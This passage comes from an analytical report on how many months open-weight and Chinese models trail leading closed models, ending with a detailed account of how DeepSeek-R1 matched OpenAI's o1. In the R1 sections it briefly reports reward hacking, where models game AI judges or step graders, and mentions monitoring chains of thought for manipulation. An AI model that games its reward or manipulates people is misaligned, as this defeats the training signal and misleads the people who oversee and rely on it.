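The first closed model to score at least 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out 5 months before K2.6. The best closed model before that, GPT-5 Pro, came out 6.4 months before K2.6. So the lag is between 5 and 6.4 months.

K2.6's score of 151.6 is a little over two-fifths of the way from GPT-5 Pro's to Gemini 3 Pro's. If the frontier rose steadily between those two releases, it passed 151.6 in late October, which makes the lag about 5.8 months.

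Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash scores 150.9, which is closer to K2.6's score but still below it. It can't help us date the crossing because it came out in December, when Gemini 3 Pro had already passed K2.6's level.

The confidence intervals make the lag look much less certain. If K2.6's true score were 148.4, the low end of its interval, the first closed model to reach its level would be GPT-5, and the lag would be over eight months. If it were 159.3, the high end, K2.6 would have beaten every model released by that day, including GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7.

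That range is too wide because it varies K2.6's score while keeping the other models' scores fixed. Epoch estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample of its benchmark results and refitting the whole scale. Some samples stretch the top of the scale and raise all the strong models' scores together. The intervals for K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro fit this pattern, since both extend from about 3 points below the score to about 8 above it. A fairer method is to see which model scores higher within each sample.

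Epoch makes this comparison and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. K2.6 can therefore count as level with a closed model that has a somewhat higher score, which shortens its lag.

### How a gap of 8 points became four months

Epoch calculated the lag of the best open-weight model for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got an average of four months. The average gap to the frontier over the same days was 8 points. But if the frontier rises by 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take almost seven months.

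Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed model, the average lag rose from four months to six. The rest is probably because the frontier rises in steps. Epoch measures the lag from the last day before a better closed model came out, which gives the shortest lag in the range set by the nearest closed models. The rate of 14 points a year is also an average over a longer period and comes from a later version of the scores. The gap itself is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points, or about six to nine and a half months at that rate.

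The six-month figure is the better estimate of how long ago closed models first scored what open-weight models score now. The four-month figure is how far back we have to go to find a leading model that wasn't clearly better than today's open-weight models. If Epoch had fewer benchmark results, its scores would be less certain, so more pairs of models would count as level under the 5% rule, and the measured lag would shrink even if no follower had improved.

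Epoch gives two further reasons why its estimate may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

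## How long followers took to match leading models since 2023

Since 2023, followers have taken from three weeks to 16 months to match a leading model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually match each other faster than Chinese labs and makers of open-weight models match them. These times depend heavily on the capability level and index we choose.

The tables below mostly use Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI. A follower matches the leader on the day it releases a model that scores at least as high as the leader's. Epoch keeps refitting the index's scale, so the last column shows which edition the scores come from.

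### Rival leading labs

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no other company matched it on the ECI for almost a year.

| Level matched | Leader | Follower | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) | 11.6 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Google, May 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 14.4 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
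| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | OpenAI, September 2024 (o1-preview) | 2.8 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | xAI, December 2024 (updated Grok-2) | 5.7 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI, September 2024 | Anthropic, February 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 5.4 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI, September 2024 | Google, March 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 6.6 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
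| o3 | OpenAI, April 2025 | xAI, July 2025 (Grok 4) | 2.8 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google, November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 3.4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 6.0 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, November 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 (GPT-5.2) | 0.8 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, November 2025 | Meta, April 2026 (Muse Spark) | 4.6 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |

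No later model in the table stayed ahead of every rival lab for even half as long as GPT-4 did. The model with the longest lead after GPT-4 was o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models. DeepSeek matched it in January 2025, a month before Anthropic did.

Some of these lags depend on small choices about how to measure them. Google's lag behind GPT-4 would be 11 months instead of 14 if we counted to February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than to the date of the version Epoch tested. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and scored 0.1 points less than GPT-5. If we counted that as a tie, Anthropic's lag behind GPT-5 would fall from six months to under four.

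The index may also understate how quickly Anthropic progressed on its own goals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI and Google competed for the top reasoning scores in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic concentrated on making Claude good at programming.

Meta's record is the most uneven. Its Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored about 133, a level that OpenAI had passed in September 2024. Meta's next big advance on the index came a year later with Muse Spark. That release cut Meta's lag from almost 19 months to two months, because Muse Spark scored almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

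### Open-weight models

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It estimated about a year in November 2024, as Time reported, then an average of three and a half months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

Most of the difference between Epoch's earlier estimate of a year and its October 2025 estimate of about three months must come from how Epoch measured the lag, rather than from the lag shrinking in 2025. The October 2025 figure is an average over the whole period since January 2023, so it includes the months that the earlier estimate described.

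In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model to score clearly higher than GPT-4. According to Time, this took 16 months from GPT-4's release.

Llama scored 128, two points more than GPT-4. The first closed model to reach 128 was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten weeks before Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, scored 130, close enough for Epoch to treat it and Llama as level. Llama's lag was therefore 16 months measured against GPT-4, about two months against GPT-4o, and zero against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

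The lag is much longer at GPT-4's level because the frontier barely moved for a year after GPT-4. The October average gives that year little weight because it averages over score levels, and the frontier score rose very few points that year.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap widened slightly from October 2025 to May 2026, but the evidence for this is weak. The 90% interval for the October estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four months. Epoch also changed its method again, and the May estimate averages over days rather than score levels.

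Estimated lags tend to be longer for single fields. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best of them, and about seven months behind on its furniture-assembly test. The lag also seems to be longer on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates it at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

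### Chinese labs

According to Epoch AI, American companies developed every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 to the end of 2025. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch's average lag for China is twice its October 2025 average for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. The other is that the lag for China is counted from the release of the last American model that a Chinese one has matched, which, as with Llama, gives the longer of the two possible lags. The 14 months run from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 came within a point of it.

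The table shows how long some American levels stood before a Chinese lab reached them.

| Level matched | Leader | Follower | Months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | DeepSeek, May 2024 (DeepSeek-V2, within a point) | 14 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic, June 2024 | DeepSeek, December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) | 6.2 | Epoch AI, October 2025 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | 4.3 | Epoch AI, December 2025 |
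| o3 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Moonshot, January 2026 (Kimi K2.5) | 9.4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Moonshot, April 2026 (Kimi K2.6) | 8.4 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI, February 2026 | Moonshot, July 2026 (Kimi K3) | 5.3 | scaling01, July 2026 |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which Epoch dates to September 2024, scored 0.02 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Counting that as a match would cut the lag from six months to three.

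K3's row isn't quite comparable with the two above it, because K3 passed the levels of several American models at once, and GPT-5.3 Codex was the newest of them. It also passed Gemini 3 Pro, which was then eight months old. Unless another Chinese model had reached Gemini 3 Pro's level before K3, Chinese models took about as long to reach it as they took to reach GPT-5's.

### Why a 2.7% gap isn't a lag

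China looks much closer in Stanford University's *AI Index*, a yearly survey of the field, which compares ratings on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, was 2.7% behind. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described the gap as largely closed.

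But 2.7% is the difference in ratings on one date. To turn it into a lag, we'd need to know when an American model first reached Dola-Seed-2.0's rating.

The percentage doesn't mean much as a measure of the gap in points either. Only the differences between ratings matter on such a leaderboard. Its operators could subtract 1,000 from every rating without changing which models beat which, but the same gap would then be 8%.

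A gap of 2.7% is about 40 rating points. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, people would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but by the survey's own measure, the gap grew over the year in which China supposedly reached near-parity. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, which works out to people preferring o1's answer about 51% of the time.

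### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Axios reported that before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, people in Washington and at American labs took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Some commentators thought K3 had made those estimates obsolete. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, which covered his argument, put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

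Moonshot's own results do suggest a lag of weeks. It published scores on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three competing models were less than two months old.

However, scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks test vision or agent tasks, and that none is a serious test of mathematics. The Decoder reported that K3 scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

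Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. Epoch's later score moves the estimate towards the short end of that range. Zvi Mowshowitz weighed many kinds of evidence in *On Kimi K3* (2026) and thought K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

These estimates use the date K3 was announced. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights 11 days later, so the lag was slightly longer for anyone who wanted to run it themselves.

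Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open-weight model had come this close to the top before. Moonshot had released the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

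Opus 5.5 was the only model above K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, so K3.1 Pro's lag there was the time since Opus 5.5's release. Its lag on the ECI is probably longer, since K3's lag was about three times as long on the ECI as on the Artificial Analysis index.

K3.1 Pro didn't stay near the top for long. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a different measure, Progress Index v1, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match one American model.

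### Does catching up take half as long each time?

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

Since no benchmark can track progress for long, they picked a different set of tests for each era:

- For early scaling, they used school maths problems, short programming exercises, trivia and multiple-choice questions.
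- For reasoning, they used harder tests, including a mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very specialised questions.
- For the agentic era, they used tests of longer jobs, such as software engineering, web research and customer service for a bank.

They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware available when each open-weight model came out. On each test, they set the era's best result to 100 and scored every other model relative to it. A model's composite score is the unweighted average of these scores.

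| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 to 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |

The first lag is counted from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers and also released GPT-4.

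The first era began with a wide gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a composite score of 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, the first open-weight model to come near the frontier, had 39.9. A year later, Llama 3.1 405B reached 86. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1, almost level with GPT-4o's 95.5. Cloutier and colleagues say DeepSeek could come this close partly because OpenAI had been making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

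By then, OpenAI had started the second era with o1-preview. The original DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points of o1-preview, a third of the gap at the start of the first era. R1's May 2025 update closed the remaining gap. The third era began when Claude Opus 4.5 made agents reliable enough for everyday work.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude from this history that the gap moves in cycles. A leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and copy it. This part of their argument is convincing and fits the Epoch scores well. Open-weight models caught up when the frontier stalled in mid-2024, then fell behind when reasoning models arrived.

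The halving is much less certain. It is based on three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the tests partly by taste. They also chose Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agentic era, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. If we use GPT-5.2 instead, the time to catch up falls from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third.

The second figure also depends on which tests are used. On the ECI, the original DeepSeek-R1 had already passed o1-preview in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. With that figure in the table, followers caught up no faster in the agentic era than in the reasoning era.

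Cloutier and colleagues found that the leading labs released a new model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 in the second and every 51 in the third. If we measure the time to catch up in these average release intervals instead of months, Llama 3.1 405B took 2.3 intervals to match GPT-4, the updated R1 took 2.2 to match o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 took 2.9 to match Opus 4.5. By this measure, followers were no closer in 2026 than in 2024, and possibly a bit further behind.

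Cloutier and colleagues also consider the objection that American labs now spend longer on safety tests before release, which makes followers look quicker than they are. They reply that long delays aren't new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, longer than the 114 days Cloutier and colleagues estimate between the training of Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

### How far one release can move the lag

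DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, on 20 January 2025. An estimate of the lag made between those dates would have been very different from one made the day after R1's release.

DeepSeek's V3 scored 132.3 on the ECI. The newest leading model it had matched was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was seven months old by 19 January 2025. R1, released the next day, scored 139.3, above o1-mini. That cut DeepSeek's lag to 4.3 months, the shortest lag for a Chinese model in Epoch's record up to the end of 2025.

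If we count from the nearest stronger model instead, the lags are shorter but fall even more sharply. The first model to beat V3's score had come out in September, so the lag on 19 January was a little over four months. The first to beat R1's score was o1, which was then five weeks old.

V3 looked much further behind on the Artificial Analysis index. yaroslavvb found that it trailed Claude 3 Opus, the first closed model to reach its level, by 9.8 months, the longest lag of any record-setting open-weight model on his list. V3 came out less than four weeks before the release that made many people think China had caught up.

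We can learn little about the trend from a single new estimate of the lag, whether it's two months or ten, because it depends too much on whether a follower has just released a model.

### Is the lag shrinking?

On the ECI, the lag of Chinese models shrank until January 2025 and then grew again. Chinese models took 14 months to match GPT-4, six to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four to match o1-mini, but nine to match o3 and eight to match GPT-5. K3 may have reduced the lag slightly since then. *How far behind are open models?* also finds that the gap was smallest around the time of R1.

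On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag shrank from almost ten months with V3 to between two and three and a half months for the best open-weight models of spring 2026, and K3 and K3.1 Pro then came even closer.

The most likely explanation is that followers have gained ground mainly in coding and agent tasks, which make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI includes more of the mathematics that K3 did badly on. If so, followers are catching up in some of the work that customers pay for most, but not in general.

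The trends of individual labs don't clearly show whether the American lead is growing. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai gains 16.2 ECI points a year, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. At those rates, Z.ai would slowly catch OpenAI, and Moonshot would stay about as far behind OpenAI as it is now. The overall American lead grows in his forecast because of Anthropic's faster rate, which depends heavily on one model.

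Even a steady lag in months means a growing gap in capability when the frontier advances faster. A follower four months behind trailed by about two points at the frontier's old rate of progress, but trails by almost five at the rate since reasoning models appeared. Mowshowitz similarly writes that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

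## How DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models

DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models faster than Chinese models usually match American ones. The case is also unusually well documented, because DeepSeek published the training method, the scores and eventually the cost.

### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the method only in general terms. Before answering a question, o1 writes out its working in a long "chain of thought". OpenAI trained it to do this well by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Charts in the announcement showed that o1's score on a maths exam kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.

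OpenAI didn't disclose what earned a reward, which tasks it used or how much compute the training took. It also hid o1's raw chains of thought and showed users only a summary. One of its stated reasons was "competitive advantage". Another was that it might want to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating people.

Cloutier and colleagues mention other clues that competitors had, such as OpenAI's earlier paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. They add that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the algorithm it would later use for R1. So DeepSeek probably worked on the problem for longer than the time between o1-preview and R1.

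On 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview came out, DeepSeek (2024) put its first competing model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two sets of maths problems. One was the AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students. R1-Lite-Preview solved 52.5% of it and o1-preview 44.6%, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the online course company DeepLearning.AI. R1-Lite-Preview did worse than o1-preview on graduate-level science questions. Users could read its whole chain of thought, but DeepSeek didn't release the weights.

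OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024 and announced a successor, o3, on 20 December. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights, on 20 January 2025.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which came out two days after the model, describes two models, R1-Zero and R1. Both start from V3-Base, DeepSeek's V3 before its training as a chatbot. R1-Zero was an experiment to see how far reinforcement learning could go without worked examples from people.

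A program could check the answer to every question in R1-Zero's training. For maths questions, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and the program compared it with the correct one. For coding questions, the program ran the model's code on test cases. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0. The model earned a second reward for putting its reasoning and final answer in the right places.

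DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also chose not to use another AI model as the judge, because a model in training tends to find answers that the judge wrongly scores as good, which researchers call reward hacking.

The algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers each question 16 times, and GRPO works out an advantage for each answer:

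advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the reward for layout, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is almost 4. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

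GRPO then adjusts the weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. To keep training stable, it limits how much one answer can count in a single update and penalises the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model of about the same size to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which makes training simpler and saves memory and compute. But in DeepSeek's own comparison on maths problems, PPO did nearly as well once the researchers had tuned it carefully, so the approach would probably have worked without GRPO.

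Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Nobody had taught the model to check its work, but its chains of thought grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Part of the rise in score came from DeepSeek doubling the maximum length of an answer after about 8,200 updates, when the score and the average length both jumped.

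The method needed a strong model to start from. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which wrote longer answers but repeated themselves and got no better at the AIME. The method did work on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters (the largest was V3-Base). The researchers concluded that these larger models already have much of the ability to reason, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute bring it out.

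DeepSeek also examined whether R1's base model might have picked up its reasoning from o1's answers on the web. It applied reinforcement learning to a small maths model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1-preview. The resulting model solved 22% of AIME problems, compared with 8% for Alibaba's own chatbot version. Its score was far below R1's, but the improvement can't have come from o1.

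### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero was hard to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, and it was weak at writing and everyday questions. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The examples came from correct R1-Zero answers, which people and V3 had rewritten in a conversational style.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
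3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained on the whole collection.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that included general requests, for which AI judges scored helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these judges only in the final 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training against them led to reward hacking.

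The extra stages did little for R1's mathematics, and its AIME score was only two points higher than R1-Zero's. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to everyday requests, R1 scored 88% to R1-Zero's 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, R1 scored four points lower than R1-Zero.

### R1's scores against o1's

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 from 17 December 2024.

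| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths exam) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

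DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. The two companies may have run the tests differently, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The 0.6-point lead on the AIME is less than a tenth of one question on a 15-question exam.

R1 matched o1 on maths and contest programming, where R1's training had been most intensive, but it was well behind on factual questions and code editing. DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because testing each answer took too long. R1 also scored slightly below the 73.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview on GPQA Diamond.

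The 2024 exams were public before R1's release, so questions like them could have been in its training data. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but admits it couldn't catch paraphrases, so it also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1 was trained. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%, while V3, which lacked R1's reasoning training, solved 22%. Most of R1's improvement in maths therefore didn't come from having seen the test questions.

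### What the reasoning stage cost

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with the training cost in its supplement. DeepSeek counted the hours its Nvidia H800 chips ran.

| Step | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
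| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

With 512 chips, R1-Zero took a little over eight days and R1 took about 80 hours.

The $294,000 is only the cost of adding reasoning to a model DeepSeek already had. It leaves out salaries, experiments on smaller models, failed approaches, and the training of V3, which cost about $6 million by DeepSeek's account. In one failed approach, DeepSeek rewarded each step of the reasoning, as in OpenAI's earlier paper. It gave this up because steps are hard to define and check, and because using a model to grade them encourages reward hacking.

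### The other replications

Several companies reached o1-preview's level at nearly the same time as DeepSeek. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, which has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1. In DeepSeek's tests, it solved 50% of AIME problems, more than o1-preview, but correctly answered only 54.5% of GPQA Diamond questions.

Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published on the same day as DeepSeek's paper, describes a similarly simple kind of reinforcement learning and reports 77.5% on the AIME. A day earlier, Google had released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scores slightly above o1-preview on the ECI. Because Google and two other Chinese companies got similar results within weeks of DeepSeek, R1 looks less like the work of an exceptional team or a lucky idea and more like something that any lab with a good base model could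 do.

Much smaller groups followed. DeepScaleR, a project cited in *RLVE* (2025), claimed to have surpassed o1-preview in maths with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. This was not a replication from scratch, because the project started from a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's answers. Other groups applied reinforcement learning directly to open base models and published their methods. By May 2025, these projects included DAPO, SimpleRL-Zoo and Logic-RL, all cited in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025), a paper on a rival algorithm.

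DeepSeek made this easier by publishing small reasoning models. It trained Alibaba's and Meta's open-weight models on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without further reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of AIME problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek instead trained with over 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning solved only 47%. Once R1's answers were available, training on them was the cheapest way to make a good small reasoning model.

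A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" among AI researchers.

### How long the match took

DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI was anything from five weeks to eight and a half months, depending on what we count as a match.

| What counts as a match | Months |
|---|---|
| R1 matches o1 on the AIME, counting from o1's release | 1.1 |
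| R1-Lite-Preview passes o1-preview on the AIME | 2.3 |
| R1 passes o1-preview on the ECI | 4.3 |
| A Chinese model (Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) passes o1 on the ECI | 7.2 |
| R1's May 2025 update passes o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' tests | 8.5 |

The shortest figure for the lag is the most misleading, because OpenAI had a model nearly as good as R1 at maths more than four months before R1 came out. OpenAI published scores for the unreleased o1 on 12 September 2024, including 74.4% on the AIME.

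The 4.3-month lag is a fair figure for o1-preview, released in September 2024, and score thresholds on single benchmarks give the same figure. But R1 probably hadn't caught up with the full o1, released that December, except in maths and contest programming. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, R1 has 139.7 and the full o1 has 142.7, and their 90% confidence intervals don't quite overlap. R1 had clearly passed o1-preview.

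Even the May 2025 update scored slightly below o1 on this index. *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1*, another DeepLearning.AI article, described the update as approaching o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o3 was five points ahead of it on the ECI.

OpenAI had announced o3 a month before R1 appeared, so R1 never matched the best model OpenAI was known to have. No Chinese model matched o3 on the ECI until Kimi K2.5, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. The 13-month figure is rough because OpenAI changed o3 before releasing it.

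R1's practical value is also in doubt. Cloutier and colleagues claim that no one used it for "economically valuable work", unlike the Chinese models of 2026. That is surely an exaggeration, but R1 was strongest at exams and contests, and few companies pay for those skills.

### Amodei's early-curve explanation

A week after R1's release, Amodei argued that R1 was much less interesting as engineering than V3. In his account, labs had mainly scaled up pretraining from 2020 to 2023, training models on ever more internet text. In 2024 they added a second stage, reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Because this stage was new, everyone was still spending little on it, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains.

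Suppose each tenfold increase in spending brings the same improvement. The first increase, from $100,000 to $1 million, costs an extra $900,000, which any serious lab can afford. A later one, from $100 million to $1 billion, costs an extra $900 million. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget can keep up with the first increase but not the later one.

Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained model. He took DeepSeek's description of its training at face value and set aside reports that it had used the outputs of Western models.

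Later evidence supports this explanation. Amodei guessed that turning V3 into R1 was "probably very cheap", and eight months later DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000. DeepSeek's failures with small models and the cluster of replications in January also fit his condition that the starting model be strong.

R1-Zero arguably strengthens Dario Amodei's case, because it suggested that labs could teach reasoning without paying people to write out examples. One reader of a repost, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, complained that Amodei had passed over R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzle test thought significantly more important than R1.

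Companies were working to raise their spending on the second stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Amodei also predicted that as they did so, it would "rapidly cease to be true" that several of them could make good reasoning models.

Followers did find it harder to catch up for a while. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, nine American reasoning models each set a new record between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. The first Chinese model to match each of them took 6.7 months on average, about 50% longer than R1's 4.3 months. The times ranged from 3.8 months to match Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4 months to match o3.

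But the number of companies that could make good reasoning models went up. Just over a year after o1's release, seven other companies had passed it on the ECI: Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Old levels of capability always get cheaper to reach, so this alone doesn't refute Amodei. It matters more that Chinese companies also kept up with the new records, and that they took turns being the first to match them. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were each the first Chinese company to match at least two of the nine American models, while DeepSeek was never first again.

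Followers continued to catch up especially easily in mathematics, where checkable answers are plentiful. OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* that in November DeepSeek released an open-weight model that could do the same. The lag was about four months, the same as R1's behind o1-preview, although this was a specialist model and DeepSeek tested it after the competition.

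The lag on the ECI has also fallen from its peak. Kimi K3 took 5.3 months to match GPT-5.3 Codex, the last of the nine, only a month longer than R1 took to match o1-preview. Amodei was right about why R1 was so quick and cheap, but his prediction that such quick followers would soon disappear was wrong, at least through the summer of 2026.

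## Whether equal scores mean equal capability

A follower that matches a leader's scores usually hasn't quite matched its capability, contrary to premise 2. Followers tend to do worse on tests they couldn't prepare for, and relying on those tests can add four to six months to the measured lag. Even then, followers are months rather than years behind, and their models now do plenty of real work.

### Public and private tests

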